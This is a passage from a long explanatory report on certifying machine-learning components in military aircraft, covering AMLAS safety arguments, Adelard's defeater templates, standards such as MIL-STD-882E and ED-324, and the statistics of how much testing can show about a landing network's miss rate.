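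Such tasks would tell a programme manager what work to pay for. They would not make the network traceable to its requirements, though, because a developer can answer every question about the data carefully and still have a network that misses orange capes. Completing the tasks set for conventional code is also only indirect evidence of safety, but engineers have decades of experience with those tasks and little with the ones for machine learning.

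The US Army has placed more emphasis on analysing the whole system. Mutuel's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* describes work at the Aviation and Missile Command, whose safety office thinks current safety requirements are probably not suited to AI. The office has begun to update its software safety regulation, including how it sets the level of rigour. For now, it expects to handle only AI whose decisions a person can override.

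The command supplements its older methods with system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). Analysts list the commands that pass between people, software and equipment, and then ask when each command could be dangerous. For the supply aircraft, take the command to descend:

- The aircraft doesn't descend, although the clearing is empty and a wounded soldier needs the blood on board.
- It descends onto somebody.
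- It descends too late, after somebody has walked into the clearing.
- It stops descending too soon and drops its load from a height.

STPA suits learned components because it doesn't assume that an accident requires a failure. The Nimrod may have burned with every part working as designed, and a network that has never learned about orange capes isn't broken either. When the command applied STPA to its plans for future helicopters, it found missing interfaces and produced new test cases. The analysis shows which of the network's answers would be dangerous, but not which pictures will produce them. Mutuel therefore calls such methods an avenue, not a complete solution.

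Some American authors are moving closer to the British approach. Jin (2025), for example, proposed that the Department of Defense use a process based on claims about a system, intended to field AI quickly without overlooking critical risks.

### Waiting for 882F

These separate efforts partly make up for an outdated standard. The Air Force drafted a successor, MIL-STD-882F, in January 2021. Green quotes its covering letter, which called the existing guidance on machine learning and AI "woefully lacking" and said that software safety analysis had long assumed "deterministic software". The draft included some AI safety tasks for contractors, but its criticality matrix and index for AI were unfinished.

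Once training stops, a network like the one on the supply aircraft is normally still deterministic, in that it gives the same answer each time it receives the same picture. But engineers can no longer work out that answer in advance by reading the program.

The draft did not become the new standard. In September 2021 the Pentagon chartered a joint working group to decide whether to revise 882E, cancel it, or replace some or all of it with non-government standards. An amended edition followed in September 2023. DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024) links that edition to a plan for reducing civilian harm. The group scheduled six meetings between August and October 2024 to review the 62 gaps in the standard. Any 882F would come out in increments, and the Air Force would then decide what to put in an 882G.

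No 882F appears to have come out by December 2026. The US Air Force's rules for Arnold, issued on 1 May 2026, still refer to the amended 882E, and a standards catalogue lists the US Air Force edition of September 2023 as current. The Department of Defense's undated page *System Safety Engineering* still lists the working group as updating the standard. American programmes that buy learned components therefore use a software method from 2012, with any additions their own service has made.

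### Ordinary software is incomplete too

A sceptical engineer could reply that this comparison is too generous to conventional software, whose requirements are never complete either. The Ministry of Defence's code of practice for munitions supports this view. According to the code, faults often begin with poorly captured requirements, and some may stay hidden until an unusual combination of inputs occurs, however carefully engineers work. It adds that most programs are too complex to test completely, and that a passed test shows only that no fault appeared under the conditions tested.

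A traced program can still have a flaw like the orange capes. Every link in the wind example could be correct and the aircraft could still crash in a gust, because the rule averages ten readings and nobody wrote a requirement about gusts. The record shows that the code does what the engineers asked, but they may have asked for the wrong thing.

Learning from data is not always the problem either. Nagy and Sivapragasam count a function as AI for safety purposes if developers build it from approximate data or from a sample of the cases it will handle. That would include a straight line fitted to test flights to predict fuel use. But the line has only two numbers, so an engineer can read them, plot the line and see that it predicts negative fuel use at low speeds. Conventional programs also contain settings that somebody found by trial and error.

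A large neural network differs in kind from ordinary software because it has no readable account of how it reaches its answers that an engineer could compare with the requirement before the aircraft flies. It also has more possible inputs, vaguer requirements and far more numbers that nobody chose individually, but these are only differences of degree.

That account also helps engineers judge what a test shows about untested inputs. Even ten wind readings can combine in far too many ways to test them all, but an engineer can read the rule and see that it treats every average above 25 knots alike. A test at 26 is therefore good evidence about 40, provided the code follows the rule. An engineer has no comparable rule showing which photographs of a person the network will treat alike. The network might detect a soldier in bright sun by the shadow on the grass and miss the same soldier under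 cloud. The Ministry of Defence warns that AI can respond to different features of the data from those a human would use.

The repairs also differ. Once somebody notices the gusts, an engineer can add a line to the wind rule, check what else uses that line and repeat the tests linked to it. To fix the problem with capes, engineers add pictures and retrain the network, which can change any of its two million numbers. The new network may detect people in orange but miss a few in green whom the old one detected, and no record of links would show which earlier trials the engineers can safely skip.

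## How a safety argument for a trained model is built

Nobody can trace the landing network's two million numbers to its requirements, so the contractor has to base the safety argument on how engineers specified, trained and tested the network. Researchers at the University of York have a method for this called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out an early version. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains the method using the example of a car that must recognise stop signs.

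AMLAS has six stages, which run alongside the development of the model. Each stage has a set of activities and a pattern, which is a diagram of an argument with blanks for the project's details. Engineers fill in the patterns and join them into a safety case for the learned component. They often have to return to earlier stages. For instance, if late tests show that the network fails in low sun, they may have to write a new requirement, collect new pictures and retrain the network.

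### Scope and requirements

The scoping stage supports the claim that the network meets the safety requirements allocated to it in a stated environment. Most of the evidence describes what the aircraft does with the network's output, what sort of clearings it will visit, and which hazards the network could cause. The requirements should make sense for any technology that could do the job. For the car, the York researchers start from how many stop signs it would pass in 1,000 miles of driving and how many it could acceptably miss.

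The same reasoning applies to the aircraft. If the accountable person would accept 0.05 expected descents onto a person over the aircraft's life, and the aircraft will encounter five people in that time, the network may miss no more than 1 person in 100. Another requirement might allow the network to misclassify 1 empty clearing in 50 as occupied, which would cause about 100 aborted landings over ten years.

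A network may get several pictures of the same object, which complicates the calculation. The car's camera records each sign in many video frames, so Paterson and colleagues require a correct detection in 95 per cent of the frames in which a stop sign is within 80 metres. Suppose the aircraft took ten pictures before descending, and climbed away if the network found a person in any of them. If the misses were independent, a network that missed people in 63 pictures out of 100 would still meet the limit, because 0.63 to the power of ten is about 0.01. But a network that can't recognise an orange rain cape will probably miss its wearer in all ten pictures. Scoping fails when somebody makes an assumption such as independence without noticing. The AMLAS pattern includes a place to record assumptions, but it relies on the hazard analysis having produced the right requirements for the network.

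Engineers then translate these requirements into ones they can test a model against. AMLAS calls for at least one on performance and one on robustness, which is the ability to keep performing when conditions vary. For the landing network they might read:

- Performance: across the mix of people expected in service, the network answers "occupied" for at least 99 in 100 pictures that contain a person. It answers "clear" for at least 98 in 100 pictures of empty clearings.
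- Robustness: it also detects at least 99 in 100 people under every combination of the conditions below.

| Condition | Range |
|---|---|
| Light | Bright, overcast, low sun |
| Grass | Short, long, patchy |
| Posture | Standing, crouching, lying |
| Hidden by branches | Not at all, up to a tenth, up to half |

The claim here is that a network that meets the translated requirements also meets the original ones. The evidence is either expert review or simulated landings using a network that meets the translated requirements.

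The measure that engineers choose may not match their original requirements. The stop sign example requires a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a single score that combines missed objects, false detections and badly placed boxes. Meeting that minimum does not by itself guarantee correct detection in 95 per cent of frames, so the York researchers say the project must also show that the original requirements are met.

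The list of conditions may also be incomplete. The one above gives 81 combinations but leaves out clothing, and adding five kinds of clothing would make 405.

### Training data

Like JSP 936, AMLAS relies on data requirements. Paterson and colleagues want the data to have four properties:

| Property | Meaning | Requirement for the landing network | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | The data resemble the real equipment and surroundings | Every picture comes from the aircraft's type of camera, over the planned kind of clearing | The pictures come from army exercises, where nobody wears local dress |
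| Complete | The data cover all the listed conditions | At least 50 pictures of people for each of the 81 combinations | A condition missing from the list is also missing from the data |
| Balanced | Each answer has enough examples | Half the pictures show a person | The same ten soldiers appear in most of them |
| Accurate | Labels and measurements are right | Two people label each picture separately, and a boot at the edge counts as a person | Both overlook a soldier in camouflage, and the network learns that the clearing is empty |

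The properties can conflict. Fifty pictures for each combination makes 4,050 pictures of occupied clearings. Somebody is in the landing area at 1 in 1,000 ordinary landings, so collecting that many pictures would take about four million landings. The contractor therefore has to stage most of the pictures with volunteers or generate them by computer, which makes the set more complete and balanced but less like real operations.

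The evidence for this stage is a report justifying the data requirements, a log of how engineers produced the data, and the results of checks on the finished data sets. In the stop sign example, engineers find that their pictures come from Germany and remove signs that don't appear on British roads. They also add artificial pictures of heavy rain, and merge several rare wildlife warnings into one class to make the class sizes more even. Merging them makes sense if the car should respond to every wildlife sign in the same way. But a landing contractor with only 12 pictures of people lying under branches could hide the shortage by merging them with pictures of people standing under branches.

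### Learning and verification

For the learning stage, engineers claim that they developed the model properly, which means that the type of model suits the task, its settings are appropriate, and it passes an internal test. The main evidence is a development log, which records each decision and the reason for it. For example, a team that builds a model for a car from a network trained for an autonomous truck should explain why that network is a good starting point.

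Training involves chance, so engineers usually produce many candidate networks, and several may meet the performance requirement. One might miss 6 people in 1,000 and raise false alarms at 19 empty clearings in 1,000, while another misses 9 people and raises 8 false alarms. The right choice between them depends on how serious an aborted delivery is, and engineers should explain their choice in the log. If they compare 50 candidates on the same test pictures, they are also likely to pick one that did well on those pictures partly by luck.

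Verification guards against such luck by testing the chosen network on pictures that were not used in development. The claim is that the network meets each requirement on new inputs. Paterson and colleagues want someone independent of the developers to manage these pictures and to choose realistic cases that are likely to cause errors.

The overall miss rate on the verification pictures can therefore differ from the miss rate in service. Suppose the network misses 0.5 per cent of people in the open and 5 per cent of people who are half hidden. If half the verification pictures show half-hidden people, it misses 2.75 per cent of the people in them. If only a tenth of the people in real clearings are half hidden, it will miss 0.95 per cent. The network then meets the performance requirement but fails the robustness requirement, which sets a separate limit for half-hidden people.

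For some networks, engineers can add a mathematical proof that small changes to a picture won't change the network's output. The York researchers describe a tool, DeepCert, that adds a measured amount of simulated fog to pictures. In their example, the car's network meets its requirement up to a fog level of 0.5, which would be enough if the car never encounters thicker fog in normal operation. The proof covers only the pictures in the verification set and the kinds of change that engineers have modelled, which don't include an orange cape. Such methods also can't yet handle many of the large networks that industry uses.

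Verification can fail even when the network passes every test. The people who choose the test pictures work from the description of the environment written during scoping, so they may omit anything the description doesn't cover. Engineers can also spoil a good test set by fixing the network and testing it again on the same pictures, which then become part of development.

### The network in the aircraft

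At the deployment stage, the claim is that the network still meets its original safety requirements once it is part of the whole system. Engineers log their assumptions about the hardware, the supporting software and the inputs, check that the real equipment matches, and test the integrated system. The car's computer, for example, needs a lighter software library that stores the network's numbers less precisely, so engineers repeat the verification tests on that computer. On the supply aircraft, a mechanic might later fit a replacement camera that records colours slightly differently. Engineers would know to repeat the tests only if they had logged the original camera's colours as an assumption.

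Some hazards become apparent only when a system is in use. Paterson and colleagues describe a system for diagnosing prostate cancer that could correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the diseased tissue on its map. The developers had not identified this hazard during design, and discovering it led them to re-examine their hazard analysis.

### Adelard's templates and the place of doubt

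AMLAS leaves some doubts out of its diagrams. In the scoping pattern, for example, the York researchers omit the arguments for trusting each description, to keep the diagram clear. The British safety consultancy Adelard made doubt much more prominent in templates it wrote for the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research arm. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) intended the templates for autonomous systems with learned components, and used an uncrewed transport vehicle and a surveillance drone as examples.

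The five kinds of step in an Adelard argument are splitting a claim into parts, replacing it with an equivalent claim, making it more precise, calculating or proving a value, and attaching evidence. Each step also needs a side claim giving the reason the lower claims are enough to support the upper one. For the landing network, the upper claim might be that it misses at most 1 person in 100 in service, and the lower claim that it stayed within that limit on the verification pictures. The side claim is that those pictures resemble what the aircraft will photograph, which is much harder to support than either number.

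Doubts go into the diagram as "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might not hold. A record showing that the network missed 8 of 10 people in capes is a rebutting defeater, because it suggests the claim is false. If an auditor discovers that the verification pictures came from the same exercise as the training pictures, that is an undercutting defeater. The network may still be good, but the test results are no longer good evidence of that. Engineers answer defeaters with further claims and evidence, and any they can't answer stay in the diagram. This partly answers Leveson's worry about confirmation bias, since the author has to look for objections as well as support.

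Adelard found it hardest to combine different kinds of evidence. Its template for a learned sensor starts with confidence based on how engineers developed the sensor, then updates that confidence with results from real and simulated trials. Bloomfield and colleagues call the side claim that joins the two "extremely important and technically challenging". One difficulty is that the measurements are in different units. A benchmark gives a score on general photographs, a test for one task gives the percentage of objects found, and a road trial gives the miles between problems.

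An example in the templates shows how weak a claim can be even after a large trial. In 1.4 million miles, self-driving cars had 110 disengagements, in which a human driver took over. From this, Adelard speculatively suggests a claim of at most 89 crashes per million miles, with 95 per cent confidence. Conventional vehicles in the United States have about two crashes per million miles. A limit of 89 is far too high to show that the self-driving cars were as safe as human drivers, though it doesn't show that they were worse.

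The templates list possible remedies for each defeater. For the difficulty of comparing and combining performance measures, they list only "further research". Evidence also needs further evidence to show that it is trustworthy, and Adelard warns that this can become "horribly recursive".

The York researchers object that Adelard's templates, like several similar proposals, don't explain how to connect the argument to model development. The objection is fair, since AMLAS does tell engineers which document belongs in which part of the diagram. But an AMLAS safety case with no defeaters gives a reviewer little help in finding its weakest step. A contractor could use AMLAS to organise the work and add Adelard's side claims and defeaters wherever the evidence is weak.

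### The American proposal

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) is the American proposal for claims-based assurance, from the Pentagon's AI office, the MITRE Corporation and Johns Hopkins University. It covers performance as well as safety. The main claim an assurance argument must support is that, within its defined scope, a system will "achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks" throughout its life. A supply aircraft that never hit anyone but brought its load back undelivered on half its flights would not meet this standard.

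The claim is broad partly because separate reviews can each miss the same weakness. A cyber security team may look for ordinary software flaws while a safety board checks that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable. Neither might notice that an enemy could print a pattern that makes the robot's camera misread a scene.

The process has three phases. Developers first define the claims and plan how to support them. They then assess and improve the system until the people named in the plan accept its assurance case. After that, they monitor the system in service and reassess it when something changes.

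The proposal leaves the acceptable level of risk, the assessment methods and the division of responsibilities to each organisation. This makes it easy to combine with existing processes such as MIL-STD-882E, but two programmes could follow it correctly and still demand very different evidence for the same landing network. Kapusta and colleagues accept that practical use needs more detail. Their definition of an "assured" system also depends on stakeholders having enough confidence and accepting the case, a condition the Nimrod's safety case would have met in 2005.

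### The aviation route

Civil aviation has concentrated on a standard development process. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design running down the left side and matching tests up the right. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, uses a W in its machine learning guidance, which is two Vs joined together. In the first, engineers specify, train and verify the model. In the second, they build it into the aircraft's hardware and software and verify it again.

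The second issue of the guidance covers AI that assists people or works with them. An aircraft that decides by itself whether to land fits neither description well. EASA managed a two-year research project that looked for concrete ways to comply with this kind of "learning assurance", and has since begun turning its guidance into rules.

Industry is writing the detailed standard through a joint committee formed in 2019 by EUROCAE, a European body for aviation equipment standards, and SAE International, an engineering standards organisation. The standard, numbered both ED-324 and ARP6983, initially covers only models that learn from labelled examples (supervised learning) and stop training before they enter service.

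The standard was still a draft on 1 August 2025, when EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments until mid-September. Slides the committee presented to American regulators that month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a publication target of June 2026. It isn't clear whether the committee met this target, so a contract that cites the standard should state which draft or edition it means. EUROCAE planned a supporting document on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for June 2027.

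The W-shaped process and AMLAS require much of the same work, including data requirements, separate test sets and repeated tests on the final hardware. But AMLAS produces an argument, while a process standard produces evidence that engineers met a set of objectives. A British contractor that followed the aviation standard would probably still have to write the argument, as it does after following MIL-STD-882E.

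### Enemies, secrets and unplanned missions

EU aviation safety law doesn't apply to military aircraft, so each country decides how much of the civil approach to adopt. In *Towards a Regulatory Framework for the Certification of AI/ML-based Airborne Systems*, Capdevila Llompart (2023) found that work on military rules lagged behind. At the German aerospace congress in 2025, three Airbus engineers, de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart, presented *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*, in which they tried the draft standard on two invented military systems. They concluded that the standard was highly relevant to military work but might need changes. They reported no test results, so the paper shows only that engineers can write suitable requirements.

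One of the systems finds F-15 and F-16 fighters in pictures from a tanker aircraft during refuelling. Real pictures couldn't cover all the planned conditions, so the engineers would generate more by computer. Secrecy makes the shortage worse and can leave the list of conditions incomplete. If the customer keeps secret where an aircraft will fly, it can't easily tell the contractor what people there wear. The Airbus engineers suggest involving the customer in training the model. For example, someone with access to the secret plans could ask for pictures of orange capes without explaining why.

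The other system uses infrared images to identify military vehicles, buildings and weapons. An enemy may use decoys or jam the sensor, so the engineers would put decoys in 10 per cent of the training images and 40 per cent of the images used to test robustness. This prepares the network for decoys the engineers know about, but an enemy will look for others.

An enemy also changes what a miss rate means. The landing network's figure of 1 in 100 depends on people turning up in the clearing without regard to the network's weaknesses. If an enemy can choose what the camera photographs, the network's worst case matters more than its average. Even without knowing how the network works, someone could keep the supplies from arriving by laying dummies in every clearing. Kapusta and colleagues add that an enemy may have tampered with the training data long before the aircraft flies.

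The target recognition example also has a troubling safety grade. The engineers assign it level E, the lowest, reasoning that it has no safety effect because a human operator makes the decisions. That follows the logic of flight safety, since a wrong label won't make the aircraft crash. But a wrong label could still contribute to a death, as with the farmer's van. De Cacqueray and colleagues recommend following the full process anyway, for the sake of the mission.

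The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) criticises the habit of training and testing models on a few curated datasets, away from the systems that will use them. An annex proposes ten steps, from first idea to monitoring in service. Each step ends in a review, and military reviewers can take part from the start. Because the possible tests are endless, engineers would work out what makes a situation dangerous and use that to group the tests into scenarios. They would separately assess the risk from scenarios they had not considered. That assessment is necessary, but it runs into the same difficulty as the capes.

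Missions also take aircraft outside the planned conditions. The contractor can extend an AMLAS argument to landings in fresh snow by collecting pictures of snow, but the army may need to land the aircraft in snow before the pictures are ready. The Airbus engineers want quicker updates than civil aviation normally allows, but each update changes the network, so the contractor has to repeat at least part of the verification and deployment work before anyone can rely on the old conclusions.

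### What a completed argument can hide

A critic could say that filling in a pattern makes an argument look stronger than it is. The landing contractor could complete every part of AMLAS with data that satisfy all four properties, and the network could pass its test on independent pictures but still miss people in capes. The argument is weakest at the step from the data to what the network learned from them, which no document in the safety case describes directly.

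The measurements can have the same weakness. In the refuelling example, engineers need equal numbers of sunny and cloudy pictures and sort them by average brightness. A sunny picture in which a dark aircraft fills most of the frame could be counted as cloudy, and the totals would still match the requirement.

Defenders can point out that AMLAS claims only that the data requirements make it *possible* to develop a model that meets the safety requirements, not that good data proves good behaviour. The verification tests have to show that the model meets them. Paterson and colleagues also warn that reusing an argument in the wrong setting can be dangerous, and Bloomfield and colleagues describe their templates as scaffolding for thought, not forms to fill in.

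These replies are convincing about the logic of the method, but they rely mostly on verification. Independent testers can correct a developer's optimism, but are less likely to correct a bad description of the environment if they use the same description. A useful safeguard would be to ask people who know the landing grounds, and haven't read the list of conditions, to write their own.

The other main objection is that every stage depends on expert judgement. Experts choose the conditions, decide how much data is enough, justify the type of model and pick the difficult test cases. Adelard lists a shortage of suitable experts as a separate defeater, and Ministry of Defence organisations report the same shortage. A small group of people who all trained on the same army exercises could fill in all six patterns and all overlook the same problem.

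A structured safety argument for a trained model depends on judgement, as conventional safety work does, but it at least records who made each judgement and why. An auditor can then ask why the contractor chose 50 pictures for each combination and not 500. The record makes the judgement easier to challenge but doesn't make it correct, and an auditor who knows little about neural networks may have no basis for disagreeing with the answer.

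The case studies suggest that the early judgements are the hardest. Paterson and colleagues describe an application of AMLAS to the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and drugs for patients with sepsis. Clinicians, engineers and safety specialists had to define unsafe treatment together before they could write requirements for the model. A separate team that applied AMLAS to emergency braking for pedestrians also stressed the importance of context and requirements, and found simulation useful. Another study produced a complete argument for a wildfire alert system, based on the hazards of missing a real fire and reporting a false one.

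These studies show that engineers can apply AMLAS to realistic systems. The York researchers claim only "some evidence of applicability", mostly for supervised learning, and say their work doesn't primarily concern generative models such as large language models. They still list basic questions as open, including how to set precise safety measures and how to justify the data requirements. In their summary of the case studies, they don't report how many errors AMLAS uncovered that other methods would have missed.

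## How much testing can show

Independent testers verify the landing network by counting how many people it misses in new pictures. A simple formula gives the number of pictures they need, which grows quickly as the acceptable miss rate falls.

### The rule of three

If the network misses a person with probability *m*, the chance that it detects everyone in *n* independent trials is

(1 − *m*)ⁿ

A network that misses 1 person in 100 would get through 100 trials without a miss 37 per cent of the time, so a clean run of that length is weak evidence. It would get through 300 trials without a miss only about 5 per cent of the time. Testers who see 300 clean trials can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the miss rate is below 1 in 100. This confidence level means that a network with a miss rate of 1 in 100 or worse would pass such a test at most about 1 time in 20, not that the network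 tested has a 95 per cent chance of being good enough.

To find the limit for any number of trials, testers set the chance of a clean run to 0.05 and solve for *m*:

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and that of 1 − *m* is close to −*m* when *m* is small. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the exact formula for small medical trials. In their example, a cancer drug permanently damages the hearing of up to 31 per cent of patients. If seven patients take it with a protective treatment and none loses any hearing, doctors can be 90 per cent confident only that the rate with the treatment is below 31 per cent. The approximation 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three, suits samples of more than 30, according to *Systematic reviews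 of adverse effects*.

Each miss increases the number of trials that testers need:

| Misses in the trials | Trials needed to show at most 1 miss in 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | About 300 |
| 1 | About 474 |
| 2 | About 630 |
| 10 | About 1,700 |

The earlier record of 10 misses in 1,000 gives a best estimate for *m* of 1 in 100, but at 95 per cent confidence it shows only that *m* is below about 1.7 in 100. Testers should also fix the number of trials before they start. A team that plans 300 trials, extends them to 474 after one miss and then to 630 after a second gives a bad network three chances to pass.

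Only landings with a person in the clearing provide information about *m*. With someone there at 1 landing in 1,000, getting 300 encounters from ordinary flying would take about 300,000 landings, the entire working lives of 60 aircraft. The contractor therefore has to stage the trials. Staging 300 is practical, but showing a miss rate of 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials, or nearly three years at one every five minutes, day and night.

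The aircraft's requirement is modest because people are seldom in the clearing. If someone is there at 1 landing in 1,000, a miss rate of 1 in 100 means the aircraft descends onto somebody at only 1 landing in 100,000. But the figure of 1 in 1,000 also needs evidence. If it came from seeing five people in 5,000 landings, the true rate could be about twice as high at the same level of confidence.

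### Why very low failure rates are out of reach

Two papers from 1993 explain why testing alone can't show the failure rates that some software needs. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with one chance in a billion of failing during a 10-hour flight. A single copy would run for over a million years, on average, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce this to 114 years, but such systems are usually too expensive to test more than ten at once.

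They also examined two shortcuts. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. For one experimental program, this method predicted that engineers would have to remove 23 faults and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

The other shortcut is redundancy. If three programs vote, and each fails independently once in a million runs, the vote fails about three times in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli found no practical way to show that the failures are independent. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict.

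If the network misses 1 person in 100 and the heat-sensing camera considered earlier finds nine in ten of those, the two sensors together miss 1 person in 1,000. To show this directly, testers need about 3,000 trials in which the pair misses no one. They could instead test the camera only on people the network has missed. This would take 30 trials without a miss, but they would need to run the network on about 3,000 people to find those 30. Testing the camera on 30 people chosen without regard to the network would take far less testing, but it assumes that the two sensors fail independently.

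Butler and Finelli accept that testers can measure very low failure rates if a system acts rarely and they can test it quickly. The landing network is close to this exception because it makes only one or two decisions a day. A computer that takes a tenth of a second per picture could process 300,000 pictures in about eight hours. It is difficult to obtain that many realistic pictures and to know for certain that each one contains a person.

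Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a period without failures. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees software run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To give it an even chance of lasting a million hours, the observer must have already thought it had about that chance before the test.

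Evidence besides testing could justify such confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini found that it usually adds little. If a company's methods have succeeded on all ten of its earlier projects, Littlewood and Strigini's formula puts the chance of success on the next at 11 in 12, even if that project is similar to the others. Combining a good record with failure-free testing raises confidence, but not by the factor of thousands that the most demanding systems require.

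### When the assumptions fail

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use, that the network stays the same and that the testers know the right answers. A safety case has to support each assumption separately, because trials without failures do not show that any of them holds.

If 300 pictures show the same ten soldiers, they count as fewer than 300 independent trials. In the worst case, the result depends entirely on which soldier is in the picture, so the testers have run only ten trials and the limit on the miss rate is 26 in 100. Repeated photographs in the same clearing or under the same cloud cause the same problem.

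The second assumption, that the trials resemble real use, fails if some people in real use wear orange rain capes and nobody in the test pictures does. 300 trials without a miss would still support a miss rate of no more than 1 in 100 for people dressed like those in the trial, but not for anyone in a cape. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), an assessment by the National Academies, the main US scientific advisory body, treats this as one form of "distribution shift". A common example is a medical imaging system that developers train at a university hospital and then install at a hospital with very different patients.

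Testing each combination of conditions separately gives some protection but requires many trials. The network's robustness requirement covers 81 combinations. If the network misses nobody in 50 pictures for one combination, testers can claim only that it misses fewer than about 6 in 100 people under those conditions. To show a miss rate below 1 in 100 for every combination, they need about 24,300 trials without a miss. Adding five kinds of clothing as another condition would raise this to 121,500.

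Retraining breaks the third assumption. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the repair can make a program. If engineers retrain the network to recognise capes, the 300 clean trials were run on a network that the aircraft no longer uses. Testers can easily run the new network on the old pictures, provided those pictures played no part in the repair.

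Wrong labels can hide failures. Suppose the people who label pictures from ordinary flights overlook 1 person in 200, and the network misses all of those people too. The tests count its answers as correct. To show that the true miss rate is at most 1 in 100, testers must then show a rate of at most about 1 in 200 on the labelled pictures, which takes 600 trials with no recorded misses. If the labellers may have overlooked 1 person in 100, no number of such trials is enough. Staged trials largely avoid this problem because the testers know where they put everybody.

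### Weighting the tests by how the system is used

Some researchers have tried to build these complications into the calculation. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, divide all possible inputs into small cells. For each cell, they estimate how often an input will fall there in use, and how often the network gives a wrong answer when they vary the input slightly. The overall failure rate is the sum, over all cells, of

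(share of inputs in the cell) × (failure rate in the cell)

For the landing network, one group of cells might contain people in orange capes. If these people make up 1 per cent of everyone in clearings and the network misses 80 per cent of them, they add 0.8 misses per 100 people. If the army issues more capes and the share rises to 10 per cent, engineers can update the figure to 8 per 100 without repeating any tests.

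Dong and colleagues, who include two Dstl scientists, first tried the method on points scattered over a square, which they divided into 62,500 cells. The average failure rate was 0.30 per cent when they weighted every cell equally. It rose to 0.49 per cent when they weighted each cell by how often inputs fell in it, because the errors clustered where inputs were most common.

But the network's error rate on an ordinary test set was 1.8 per cent, nearly four times the weighted estimate. One possible reason is that, in cells with no data, the researchers take the network's own majority answer as the truth, so a cell where it is consistently wrong counts as correct. Their upper limit of 0.4899 per cent, at 97.5 per cent confidence, also looks too low. It fits their formula only if the figures they list as variances are really standard deviations. If they are variances, the limit should be about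 0.88 per cent.

Photographs are harder to test because a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains nearly 200,000 numbers, which creates far too many possible cells to examine. The researchers therefore used a second network to compress each image to eight numbers, and tested only a sample of cells. They tried this on a simulated underwater vehicle that recognised objects such as pipes and oil barrels, and on a real ground robot that recognised traffic signs. Training the underwater vehicle's network to resist small disturbances lowered its estimated failure rate. But the same kind of training cut the robot's score for detecting signs from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the researchers warned that such training could make a network like the robot's less reliable.

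Their method requires engineers to state how often they expect each situation, which an overall miss rate does not show. It also depends on seven listed assumptions, and the researchers say that one of them, that the estimates for different cells are independent, is hard to justify in practice. If nobody in the operational data wears a cape, cells containing capes get almost no weight, however badly the network performs there.

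### Allowing for bad labels and unplanned use

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases*, keep the ordinary test but adjust the result it must achieve. In their invented example, a car may miss at most 2 stop signs in 1,000 without giving a warning. They want 99.99 per cent confidence that it meets this limit, and they have 100,000 test pictures of stop signs. If all the labels are correct and the car never leaves the German roads it is meant for, the network must miss fewer than 149 signs in the test. If 1 label in 1,000 may be wrong, it must miss fewer than 64, because they assume that each wrong label hides a failure.

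They then allow for use outside the planned conditions, where nobody has tested the network, by assuming that it always fails there. Warnings in service work in the other direction. Their example assumes that an automatic check catches 85 of about 200 dangerous errors, and they conservatively credit it with 30 per cent. A satellite position check also detects when the car has left Germany. The highest failure rate that testing may show changes as follows:

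| What the calculation includes | Perfect labels | 1 label in 1,000 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Test results only | 2.0 in 1,000 | 1.0 in 1,000 |
| Also, 1 use in 2,000 outside the planned conditions | 1.5 in 1,000 | 0.5 in 1,000 |
| Also, warnings about likely errors | 2.1 in 1,000 | 1.1 in 1,000 |
| Also, the position check | 2.5 in 1,000 | 1.5 in 1,000 |

This is a worked example, so it shows how the evidence fits together but not how well any real system performs. Some inputs are also less certain than the test results. Experts have to estimate how often the car will be outside its planned conditions, partly from records of past journeys. The credit for warnings is based on the assumption that warnings catch failures hidden by wrong labels as often as visible ones, although the hidden ones may be harder to catch.

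Kläs and colleagues recommend using software designed to recognise unfamiliar inputs, but they doubt that a safety case should give it a numerical success rate, because nobody can collect a representative sample of everything outside the planned conditions. For the landing aircraft, a contractor could measure how often such software flagged pictures of snow, but that rate would not apply to capes, smoke or anything else missing from the sample.

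### What simulation adds

A simulator can produce 300,000 pictures of people in clearings without placing anyone in long grass under a descending aircraft. It can also repeat one scene with low sun, heavy rain and different kinds of branches. But the contractor has to argue that the network's results on these pictures apply to real ones. The National Academies list the gap between simulated training data and reality as another cause of distribution shift.

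Dong and colleagues set three conditions for relying on simulation: a justified level of realism, enough coverage of the possible scenarios, and at least some real-world testing to check the simulator. Their own work on an underwater vehicle only partly met these conditions. They collected training pictures in one simulated pool and ran the test missions in a simulated tank of a different size, which made it harder for the network to succeed by memorising its surroundings. They had yet to test the vehicle in a real tank.

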